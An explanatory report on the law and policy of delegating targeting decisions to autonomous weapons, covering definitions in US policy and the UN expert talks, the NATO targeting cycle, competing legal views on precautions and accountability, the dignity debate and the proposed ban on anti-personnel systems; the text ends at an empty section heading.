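# Delegating targeting decisions to autonomous weapons: what commanders must understand, what limits can be set and how they can be checked

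## What does it mean to delegate a targeting decision to a weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can identify, select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Warships have carried such weapons since about 1980 as a last defence against incoming missiles. Newer types fly over wide areas and recognise targets with machine-learning software. Diplomats have debated autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

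Using an autonomous weapon involves delegation. A commander authorises the mission and sets its limits, an operator activates the weapon and may supervise it, and the weapon's sensors and software then determine which object it strikes. Responsibility stays with people. The CCW's member states agreed in 2019 that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained" (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*).

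Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy's air-defence radars. The commander could use a loitering munition, an unmanned aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. The Israeli-made Harpy has been able to hunt radars this way since the early 1990s. Before launch, people decide whether radars of this kind are worth attacking at this point in the campaign, which signals count as hostile, where the munition will search and when it sets off. After launch, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* by the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), the Harpy searches its area for anything that is transmitting, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile signatures and, without further human confirmation, attacks an emitter that matches. A weapon of this type may also have to rank several matching emitters.

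The stored library is the weapon's target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that cause the system to treat something as a target. People write the profile. The commander chooses a type of target, and the weapon applies the profile to select a specific one, at a time and place that nobody set beforehand. A match on radar emissions does not show who is near the antenna.

An air-defence radar is a fairly easy case because it is military equipment however it is used. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts such objects with a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while but returned to civilian use before the strike. The bus would still match its target profile after returning to civilian use.

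### Where the weapon enters the targeting process

Military staffs treat targeting as a long process with an attack near its end. NATO's version has six phases. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how it works, drawing on doctrine, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. According to Ekelhof, target selection begins before the formal cycle, when the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, approves broad sets of targets. Intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of the work. The table follows the process from objective to damage assessment, splits some phases into smaller steps, and marks the steps that involve machines.

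| Step | What happens | The machine's part today |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | Political leaders approve target sets; the commander turns aims into tasks and restrictions | Little: people do this |
| Discovery and development | Analysts find objects of interest, locate them and work out what they do | Large: software such as the US Project Maven detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images |
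| Quality control and validation | Staff judge the intelligence, then check that the object is a lawful target within the rules of engagement | Partial: software cross-checks data sources, but people judge whether a source is credible |
| Prioritisation | Staff rank validated targets against the commander's aims | Some: AI tools reportedly help |
| Matching means to targets | Planners pick the means, lethal or not, that should produce the wanted effect | Planning software supports the calculations |
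| Decision and assignment | The commander approves the list and assigns units | Little: people do this |
| Execution | A unit finds the object, confirms what it is, tracks it and attacks | An autonomous weapon can do all of this for its category of target |
| Assessment | Analysts judge what the attack achieved | Some defensive guns assess their own kills; a munition that blows itself up leaves the job to other sensors |

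Autonomous weapons take over only the last steps of the targeting sequence. Sari points out that no existing system runs the whole sequence, and he thinks it is unrealistic for a deployed weapon to do so at present. A munition in flight has far less computing power and data than a headquarters, and even headquarters have not automated the whole process.

This hands over only a few steps, but it changes how targets are validated. In NATO's deliberate cycle, staff validate a particular object and put it on a list, and the attacking unit later confirms that the object in front of it is the one listed. In the radar mission, staff validate a category of target. The signal match then serves as the validation, approval and final confirmation of the individual radar, all at once. The nearest ordinary equivalent is dynamic targeting, NATO's compressed procedure for targets that turn up too late for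 the plan, though people still run through the checks there, more quickly.

Those checks are partly legal. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has three rules that matter most here:

- **Distinction:** attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
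- **Precautions in attack:** they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective.

NATO staffs apply the rule of distinction before adding an object to the target list, and they assess proportionality before moving it to the prioritised list. When a commander orders an attack on a category of target, such as radars, neither check can cover the particular radar that the weapon will strike, because nobody yet knows which one it will be. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander can complete the verification before launch.

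### Decision support, homing weapons and supervision

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person, who then decides whether to attack. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explainer from the UN disarmament office, gives the example of a computer-vision tool that draws an operator's attention to objects in view but cannot act on them. A more consequential example is Israel's Habsora, which, according to press reports, cross-references telephone, image and location data, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone is at a given address, and then suggests targets to analysts. Such software differs from an autonomous weapon because at least one human decision comes between its output and any use of force. Sari notes that in practice some tools reduce the person's role to confirmation, so one cannot tell from the label alone how much judgment a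 human exercises.

Homing weapons also differ from autonomous ones in that people select their targets. The American HARM missile steers towards radar emissions, as the Harpy does. When a crew fires a HARM at a radar they have already identified, the seeker only guides the missile to the target they selected. If they instead widen the release settings so that the seeker may lock on to any radar of a given class within a search area, the missile comes closer to being an autonomous weapon, even if its hardware is unchanged. US policy calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) places "fire and forget" missiles in that class.

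Definitions differ on whether landmines count as autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026) observe in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the usual definition covers anti-radiation missiles and even landmines, which have existed for decades. Sari excludes mines because a mine reacts to whatever sets it off and does not choose between possible targets. His distinction is more useful for questions of delegation, although a pressure plate differs only in degree from a very simple target profile.

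Autonomous weapons also differ in whether anyone can step in after activation. A supervised weapon attacks unless the operator watching it overrides it, an arrangement often called having a human "on the loop". With a human "in the loop", the weapon waits for a human decision. An unsupervised weapon has no one to intervene, perhaps because the radio link is gone or never existed. The same aircraft can fit all these descriptions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius drone from the US company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril markets it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. The drone could therefore be an autonomous weapon, but its makers and users choose to run it as a semi-autonomous one.

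### From homing torpedoes to machine learning

Militaries have long delegated part of an attack to machines. In 1943 Germany and the United States both fielded torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a vessel's propellers. The crew intended to hit a particular ship, but the torpedo followed whatever propeller noise it detected. German submarine crews had orders to dive and go quiet after firing because the torpedo could home in on their own boat.

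The US Navy's Phalanx gun entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states later adopted it. Its radar and software search for incoming threats, evaluate and track them, fire, and assess whether the target was destroyed, with no operator input during the engagement. Such systems have remained fairly uncontroversial because they fire at missiles and aircraft where few civilians are around. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, adds that the operator sits beside the weapon, can see the surroundings change and can switch it off. It also says that a simple target profile, such as "projectile in the sky", makes it easier to understand what might trigger the gun.

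The Harpy still used a simple target profile but was not confined to a fixed location. Later weapons also have less narrowly defined profiles, using machine-learning software to recognise objects such as vehicles in camera images. Some work in swarms. UN investigators reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions with a "fire, forget and find" capability had hunted retreating forces in Libya in 2020, though the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, as able to select and attack targets without a radio link. Each of these changes weakens one of the conditions that let a Phalanx crew know what its gun would do.

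### The definitions and their edges

The American definition is the most common starting point for others. Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes supervised weapons if they can attack without further input. The directive also governs semi-autonomous weapons and guided munitions capable of automated target selection, as shown in the annotated text from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

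The other, newer reference point is a report by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses these weapons under the CCW. The group adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its Chair later told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. Paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), the term used in the UN talks, as a set of weapons and technological components "operating together", with at least one weapon among them. The set must be one that "is capable of" identifying a target, selecting it and engaging it with no human operator stepping in, and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life". Late changes, some of them made at Russian and American insistence, removed references to predictability and reliability from the report, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations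 Growing* (2026).

The three verbs follow a decade of argument. In 2015 the ICRC folded searching, detecting, identifying and tracking into the word "select". The GGE listed identification separately in 2019, its Chair dropped it from the draft of May 2025, and it was back by December. The wording matters because each function added with "and" is another condition a weapon must meet to fall under the definition, so a longer list can cover fewer weapons. Sari found at least five senses of "identify" in the group's debates, ranging from bare detection to the legal finding that something is a military objective. The radar munition identifies its target in the sense of matching it to a profile, but makes no legal finding.

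Shortly before the adoption, the Chair put some understandings on the record, which are preserved in an automatic United Nations transcript. Under these understandings, the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, so the test is what a system can do, regardless of its design purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function but did not adopt them. Lundgren and Wood think this test is far too broad. They point out that a system built only to destroy equipment can also kill, for example when debris from what it hits falls on an inhabited area.

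The Chair also explained that a weapon falls outside the characterisation when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. The weapon is still covered if they have only named a category and the system determines which members of it to attack. A weapon sent against three radars that reconnaissance photographed on a ridge that morning would therefore be excluded, because those radars are a specific group. The Harpy mission is covered because its target is any radar with certain signatures inside a defined area, which is a category.

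It is less obvious how the exclusion fits with the capability test. A drone like the Altius can carry out a complete attack on its own, which is a reason to include it. But an operator who approves each strike has arguably determined the specific target, which is a reason to exclude it.

A target group can also break up before the weapon reaches it. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's examples of a "specific target group" (a particular flight of aircraft, a particular flotilla) don't settle whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and neither does the Chair's example. If they may, more of the choice of targets passes to the drones in mid-flight,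 even though no one has changed the order.

The sharpest dispute concerns the opening words of paragraph 25. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, still used the phrase "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. Sari explains the difference in a post on the law blog EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the older wording the station was not part of the weapon. The Chair maintained that the new phrase has the same meaning and merely avoids terms that delegations understand differently, but Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may capture the data, an analytical engine elsewhere may process it, and a third unit may fire, with the roles changing from one attack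 to the next. Under the new wording and the capability test together, a component might count as part of the weapon simply because it could contribute to an attack.

Sari worries about the consequences of this breadth, though he does not call the breadth itself a flaw. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, obliges its parties to examine whether a new weapon can lawfully be used. Read literally, this duty might now extend to sensors and software that are not weapons. It is unclear whether the delegates intended this.

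The breadth also matters to the commander. If the radar munition took its cues in flight from whichever aircraft or satellite was in range, the system that carried out the attack would be a combination that nobody could have listed at launch and that perhaps nobody had ever tested as a whole.

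## May a commander delegate targeting at all?

The ICRC and most states don't think the law of armed conflict rules out autonomous weapons altogether, though a few scholars do. The dispute is about how much of the legal assessment a commander may leave to the machine. The answer depends largely on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which places the duty of precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The article doesn't specify whether they must do the checking themselves, or how long before impact they may do it.

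### Judgements that only people may make

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes the strictest of the widely held positions. It holds that machines may carry out technical tasks, but only people may determine that an attack is lawful, including that an object is a military objective. Such judgments depend on context and values, and the ICRC says no one can fully reduce them to numbers in a target profile.

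An autonomous weapon can strike without anyone acting after activation, so people must finish the legal assessment by the time they activate it. The ICRC therefore treats the attack as beginning at activation, even if the strike comes hours later. It points to the 1996 rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. Since the commander can't know what will set the weapon off, they must be satisfied in advance that every strike that might occur, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, would be lawful. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under tight limits on targets, area and duration, and with no civilians present.

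In 2021, Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported that some states held a similar view. In these states' view, a built-in safeguard such as a self-destruct mechanism cannot replace the evaluation that planners must make. Sari notes that the three researchers did not settle how long an assessment made at launch stays valid.

The ICRC's account of precautions makes that question harder because it requires attackers to keep their information current up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Instructions issued beforehand are not enough by themselves, according to the ICRC. So the commander has to judge everything before activation but cannot rely on that judgement alone. The ICRC therefore says the user must be able to monitor the weapon and switch it off or, failing that, the weapon must destroy or disable itself.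 A munition without a radio link has only the second, weaker safeguard.

### An analysis that somebody or something must do

Sari starts from the premise that attackers must verify the particular thing they are about to hit. An attacker can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Courts have taken the same view. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to let the character of a whole zone justify the attacks within it.

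Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the object under the law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that was classified. In the Harpy mission, people complete only the legal classification, because at launch there is no particular radar to confirm.

Sari then argues that if people must make every legal determination before activating a weapon, no weapon that finds its own targets could be lawful. The lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion. Since the ICRC does not accept it, Sari thinks the ICRC has to give up its claim that machines may never perform legal assessments.

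Sari argues that Article 57 settles who is responsible for checking targets but leaves open what instruments they use. Software can even apply the rule that attackers must presume civilian status in case of doubt, if the weapon holds fire whenever its confidence in a match drops below a set level. People still have to choose that level, and the standard differs between national manuals. Norway's is whether a lawful target is more likely than not, while the French and Spanish manuals require "reasonable certainty". Other things being equal, people must do the checking themselves if they could feasibly do it with more confidence than the machine. The ICRC starts from the opposite side but reaches nearly the same rule, saying that a commander cannot use the speed of an autonomous weapon as an excuse for skipping a precaution that another weapon would have allowed.

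The dilemma does not arise in every setting. If enemy warships are the only things in a stretch of sea that can match the target profile, a sound judgement about everything in that area is also a judgement about each thing in it, and no legal question is left to the weapon. If something that would be unlawful to attack might also match, the ICRC would forbid the launch, whereas Sari would allow it if the weapon can tell the objects apart well enough. In practice, they disagree mostly about these mixed environments.

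The target profile also matters most there. A Harpy confirms its target by the hostile emission, which is the feature that defines the category. Sari compares it with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition whose maker says it uses deep learning to learn what a type of target looks like. Such a weapon uses appearance as a proxy for legal status, so its check is only as reliable as the link between the two. If the software also adjusted its own profile or thresholds, it would begin to change the category that people had approved.

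A third position focuses on the decision to use the weapon. Mark Roorda, writing about NATO's targeting process in 2015, held that delegation is lawful when people make the critical decisions on when and how to use it. The international lawyer Marco Sassòli, whom Sari cites, gives a fuller version in which planners may be far from the attack in time and place as long as they define the parameters and make sure that the machine has the information it needs to apply them. This position fits military practice, since most targeting decisions come before launch. However, it leaves "critical" loosely defined, and Sassòli's second condition is demanding because even sensible instructions don't satisfy it if the weapon cannot sense the facts they depend on.

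### A strike two hours after launch

Suppose a commander launches a Harpy-type munition at ten o'clock over open farmland where the enemy keeps moving its radars. An air raid is due at half past twelve, and each radar destroyed makes it safer. The commander expects harm to one or two farm workers at most and judges that protecting the raid easily justifies that risk. When the munition finds a radar at noon, a column of displaced families has stopped beside the radar and headquarters has postponed the raid. The expected civilian harm and the military advantage, which the commander weighed to judge proportionality, have both changed, but the munition's sensor detects only the radar signal.

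| Position | The judgement that counts | What follows at noon |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | The commander's, at ten o'clock, about every strike possible during the flight | The launch was lawful only if the commander had allowed for foreseeable changes; anyone who learns of the new facts and can stop the strike must do so |
| Sari | One about this particular radar, which nobody can make until the munition has selected it | The estimate from ten o'clock is not enough; a person, the software or an automatic abort rule must deal with the families |
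| Roorda and Sassòli | The commander's choice of when, where and on what terms to release the weapon | The strike is lawful if those terms were sound and the munition had the information to apply them |

The ICRC's view depends largely on whether the commander could have foreseen the families' presence. People were fleeing the district, and two hours is long enough to expect some of them on the roads, so the commander should have shortened the search or not launched the munition. The ICRC also lets a commander count what each radar strike contributes to a wider air attack, but postponing the raid removed much of that advantage.

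Sari sees three ways to make the missing judgement. The munition could send its sensor data to a person, which would slow the attack. Its software could weigh harm against advantage, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI systems lack the judgement for this, and the munition would also need to know that headquarters had postponed the raid. The third option is for the munition to break off whenever civilians appear. This requires the least from the software, but the munition would need a sensor that can detect civilians, and it would abandon many lawful strikes. It would also find civilian buildings harder to avoid than civilians.

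In this example, Sari's reading lets a machine do legal work but makes a launch with no check at noon very hard to defend. The ICRC could accept a flight with no later check if the area were empty enough and the munition disabled itself in time.

With any weapon, some time passes between the decision to attack and the impact. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), imagines a soldier who fires a rocket at an ammunition depot with a few civilians nearby. While the rocket is in the air, dozens more civilians arrive. A court could not convict that soldier of a war crime. An autonomous weapon's two-hour search differs from the rocket's flight in how much can change and in how easily the commander could have predicted the change.

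States haven't chosen between these readings. The UN expert group's June 2026 draft called for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could require a person to make the assessment, or only to be accountable for it.

### Is it like giving an order to a subordinate?

Commanders already let subordinates choose targets. A patrol leader with orders to destroy any radar in a valley decides which one to attack and when, and nobody expects the commander to approve each attack. If that is lawful, is there a reason a commander may not leave the same decisions to an autonomous weapon?

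One difference is that the law also binds the patrol leader. The British military manual, which Sari cites, extends the duty of precaution from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The duty applies to anyone who has any discretion. A patrol leader who finds families beside the radar must therefore judge again whether to attack, whereas a munition that reaches the same scene has no second person there with that duty.

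Commanders also rely on soldiers' training, often without noticing. Soldiers have a general understanding of people as well as the rules they have learned, so a commander need not list every way someone might surrender. A munition has only its target profile and whatever its developers built or trained into it. The commander therefore has to rely on tests and operating limits for the confidence that a soldier's training would otherwise provide.

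An autonomous weapon's obedience has both drawbacks and benefits. Soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and they sometimes hold fire when they don't have to. Heller retells an episode from Anzio in 1944, when British soldiers scared off a German who was so absorbed in the spring weather that he had wandered into their line of fire. Their sergeant said they should have shot him, because now his friends would learn where the trenches were. Software would have fired if the man matched its target profile. But it also wouldn't shoot a prisoner out of rage, and Heller thinks such emotions lead to far more deaths than compassion prevents.

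Soldiers are also liable for their crimes. The risk of prison gives them a reason to take care, and their commander has a duty to punish their crimes. It makes no sense to punish a munition, and nearly all scholars accept that the law on commanders and subordinates does not apply between a person and a machine.

The comparison with a patrol shows that a commander may lawfully leave the choice of a particular target open, but not that a machine can take the subordinate's place. In law, the munition is closer to a mine, which the ICRC calls a rudimentary autonomous weapon. It is still equipment, however sophisticated its software, and all the legal duties belong to the people who use it.

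### Who answers when the weapon kills the wrong people?

Human Rights Watch and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, among others, have warned of a responsibility gap, in which an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it deliberately, but no court can convict anyone. The weapon has no guilty mind, so a prosecutor must prove that a person involved had one.

According to Heller, someone who uses the weapon in order to kill civilians acts with intent, and someone who activates it knowing that a war crime is virtually certain to result acts with knowledge. Recklessness is a lower standard, met when someone is aware that a crime could result and goes ahead anyway. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, while customary law sometimes accepts recklessness. A commander who sends a vehicle-hunting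 munition into a town, aware that it sometimes mistakes buses for troop carriers, looks reckless. But depending on how many buses there were and how long the munition flew, hitting one may not have been virtually certain, so the commander might not be liable under the Rome Statute.

The hardest case is a weapon that fails in a way nobody foresaw. Heller concedes that no one is criminally liable then, but replies that the same is true of human mistakes. A soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank commits no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. For Heller, the proper question is whether autonomous weapons will make such errors more often than soldiers do.

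This shows that the gap is old, but not that it will stay the same size. A software flaw can cause many incidents because it is in every copy of the weapon until somebody finds it, whereas a soldier's mistake usually causes only one. But Heller points out that an operator who kept using a weapon after it had behaved unpredictably could hardly plead ignorance. Before that first failure, the law of intent and recklessness has the awkward side effect of making commanders harder to convict the less they know about the weapon's errors.

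Critics add that so many people are involved in making and using the weapon, from programmers and procurement officials to the officer who launches it, that each can blame the others. Heller answers that digital records will help investigators, and that the more people are involved, the more likely it is that at least one knew of the danger. Suppose a weapon kills police because its software can't tell their uniforms from soldiers'. The officer who launched it didn't know about the flaw, but the programmer did, so Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. But aiding and abetting normally presupposes that somebody else committed the crime, and here the officer didn't. The programmer may also have known about the flaw without knowing that the army would use the weapon near a police station.

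Commanders can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Negligence is enough, because this liability covers a military commander who should have known of the crimes. The prosecutor need not name the culprit. In the case of Naser Orić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held it sufficient to show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the commander's control. But some human subordinate must have committed a crime. A careless commander can therefore be convicted on this basis if a patrol murders civilians, but not if a munition kills them through an error that nobody foresaw. Heller treats the munition's error as equivalent to a soldier's honest mistake, which removes the asymmetry, but the asymmetry remains if the error is compared with a soldier's crime.

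States are also liable. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations, even if nobody proves a guilty mind. This closes much of the gap, but the duty to verify targets only requires armed forces to make every feasible effort. If they did so and the weapon still hit a bus, there may be no violation, and the victims may have no claim.

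### The objection to a machine killing a person

Some people would object to these weapons even if a court could always find someone to convict. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a human should decide afresh each time whether to use lethal force, even if a machine would be more accurate. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer say that the victim, whether combatant or civilian, becomes a data point for machinery with no conception of what taking a life means. On this view, greater accuracy does not answer the objection, because the wrong lies in how the person is killed.

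Heller replies that the weapon only applies a rule, such as "fire if the camera image matches the database with more than 95 per cent probability", and that the people who wrote and activated the rule decided to kill.

In 2018 the ICRC raised a version of the objection that doesn't depend on the machine deciding anything. It was concerned about the link between the user's intention and the particular death. The user intends to hit vehicles with a certain signature, within a given area and over the next few hours, but arguably has no intention about the particular vehicle that is hit. Heller replies that older weapons raise the same issue. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, homes in on any submarine within its range. The CAPTOR mine of the Cold War lay on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Infantry and artillery fire into areas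 without knowing who is there, and a bomber crew at 25,000 feet can't make out the individual people below.

These examples show that killing without a specific victim in mind is nothing new, but they are less persuasive as evidence that people accept it. The torpedo and the mine are designed to hit vessels, not individual people. Heller also mentions American "signature strikes", drone attacks on unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern, but these have been heavily criticised. A defender of the dignity argument can consistently condemn them too.

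The stronger reply to the dignity argument is that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths. Sparrow, a firm critic of the weapons, grants that this would make a strong case for using them. Heller argues that states would then be obliged to use them, because they have a duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Another critic, the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, would oppose even a technologically perfect "killer robot". Heller accepts that no evidence could refute that view.

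The reply based on errors depends on evidence, and Heller presents it largely as a forecast. Much of his case rests on human weaknesses such as fatigue, fear and bias. As evidence of what machines can do, he cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer products, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people. Image recognition has improved since, but sorting product photographs doesn't test whether a system can recognise people who are hiding or trying to surrender.

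Fewer deaths could also make wars easier to start. Democracies hesitate to fight when they expect their own soldiers to die, and surveys in two Western countries found that expected civilian deaths on the other side also lower support for war. Heller considers this risk the most persuasive objection of all, but notes that it applies equally to most weapons of the past century, and that the alternative is to put soldiers at risk to restrain their leaders.

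### The proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons

The ICRC bases its proposed ban only partly on dignity. Since 2021 it has called for a treaty that would ban unpredictable systems, ban systems that target people, and regulate the rest. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Article 36, summarised the proposal at the time. In August 2026 the ICRC proposed wording for the ban on targeting people. It would cover any weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and any weapon whose target profile represents people. The draft before the UN experts contained no such ban, and in November the review conference of the existing weapons treaty failed to agree a mandate to negotiate, according to the ICRC (2026). The ban's supporters are still pressing for it, most recently in the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make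 life and death decisions* (2026).

The legal case rests on how quickly a person's status can change. A tank generally remains a military objective from launch to strike, but a soldier who is wounded or surrenders gains protection within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands, and another who is about to shoulder a rifle and fire. The two movements could look much alike to a sensor. States don't agree on a signal for surrender either. Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The status of civilians is even harder to judge, because they lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is to sell them.

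The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise surrender might leave no survivors, which could breach the ban on denying quarter. It also fears that such weapons would spread to police forces and armed groups. It concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations.

Heller objects that machines can recognise uniforms, and that this is often all distinction requires, because the law lets a combatant attack an enemy combatant at any time, even one who is asleep. But a soldier who is surrendering or unconscious still wears the uniform. To meet the ICRC's concern, the weapon must also recognise when a soldier may no longer be attacked.

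A related objection is that the argument depends on the state of technology, which changes. Diego Mauri, whom Sari cites, says that the appeal to context "proves too much" and that machine learning may make it outdated. If software came to recognise surrender better than frightened soldiers do, a permanent ban would protect nobody from error. This is a fair point against the legal case, but it doesn't address the moral one. It also depends on field evidence about surrendering and wounded people, which laboratory scores for recognising objects can't provide.

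More soldiers would also die under a ban. Heller asks why a state fighting for survival, as Ukraine is, should send people where machines could go. The military powers most able to build these weapons may also stay out of the treaty. The ICRC acknowledges this problem with anti-personnel mines, which persist because military powers won't give them up before their rivals do. It proposes banning autonomous weapons before armies field them, as states did with blinding lasers. That may already be difficult if the disputed report about the Kargu-2 in Libya is right.

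The ban would still allow the radar munition, even though it may kill the radar's crew, because its target profile describes a radar emission rather than a person. The 1997 mine treaty makes the same distinction between people and objects, banning mines that a person sets off but not anti-vehicle mines. This distinction makes sense if the concern is that a person's legal status can change before the strike. It makes much less sense if the objection is to people dying because a machine selected the target, since the crew could die that way too.

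## What must commanders and operators understand before they delegate?

An autonomous weapon is only equipment, so whether an attack is lawful depends largely on what people knew when they launched it. Understanding the weapon can mean knowing what will trigger an attack, how often the weapon errs and in which conditions, what it does when a sensor or radio link fails, or why it chose one object over another. The commander, the operator and the engineers don't all need the same knowledge, and a commander usually doesn't need to know why the weapon made a particular choice.

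### Triggers, errors and failures

Engineers describe a radar signal by measurements such as its frequency, the length of its pulses and the interval between them. A commander can do little with those numbers and needs a list of the enemy radars in the district that match the target profile, and of anything else that might match it. The other matches could include a weather radar, a ship's navigation radar, or a radar of the same make that belongs to a neutral neighbour. The operator needs the same list and must also check that the munition carries the right version of its signal library.

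An error rate means little without the conditions in which it was measured. A munition that recognises vehicles correctly 98 per cent of the time over desert in clear daylight may do far worse over a wet suburb at dusk. Failing to recognise a valid target wastes a munition, but attacking anything else may kill people who should not have died. The commander therefore needs the false-positive rate, the share of invalid objects that the system treats as targets, for conditions like those of the day. Even with a good figure, the commander needs to know which conditions nobody has tested, and the operator has to recognise when the weather or surroundings are outside the tested range. Only reviewers and engineers need the test data itself, including how many trials there were and who chose the decoys.

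A failure can put a different place in danger. A radar crew that suspects an attack will switch off its transmitter, leaving the munition with nothing to sense. Depending on its design, the munition may then dive on the last position it measured, climb away and search again, or destroy itself. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the munition may drift and search land the commander did not approve. The operator needs to know all these fallback behaviours because operating procedures depend on them. The commander mainly needs to know whether the weapon keeps searching for targets after a fault and where it could come down.

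### When do the reasons matter?

When the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, it asked that planners know why any specific object has been suggested as a target. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) reproduce its list of demands in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the think tank CNAS. This requirement makes sense for decision-support software, since a person can read the reason and reject the target. But a Harpy selects its target after launch. If it has no radio link, nobody can read the reason for its choice in time to stop the attack, and the munition destroys most of the evidence when it explodes.

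The UN expert group's July 2026 draft asked for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. According to a United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate argued at the group's final session that a person can judge anticipated effects only if the system's behaviour is predictable, and that the judgement means something only if the system behaves that way consistently. On this reading, a commander needs predictability and reliability before launch, while traceability and explainability matter afterwards, when someone has to investigate an incident and hold a person to account.

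*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, draws much the same distinction between predictability and understandability. Predictability concerns what a system will do, and understandability concerns whether a given person can grasp why it does it. A weapon can have either without the other. Anyone can understand a pressure-plate mine, but nobody can predict who will step on it. Testers might measure precisely how an image classifier performs in a narrow setting without being able to explain any of its answers. A commander deciding whether to launch could therefore know more of what matters about the classifier than about the mine.

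The reasons for a weapon's behaviour matter to a commander when they change the prediction of what it will do. For example, engineers might find that software trained to recognise rocket launchers from photographs taken mostly in forest clearings responds partly to the clearing. The commander should be told to expect false alarms in clearings, but doesn't need an explanation of the network's internal workings.

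Without such help, people tend to make up their own explanations for a system's behaviour. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical driverless supply vehicle that keeps following one platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software gives extra weight to familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow. The soldiers could easily conclude that it has bonded with the sergeant, like a working dog. That explanation predicts the vehicle's behaviour well enough at first, but it fails if the sergeant hands the beacon to someone else, because the vehicle is following the beacon.

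### Anticipating and limiting effects

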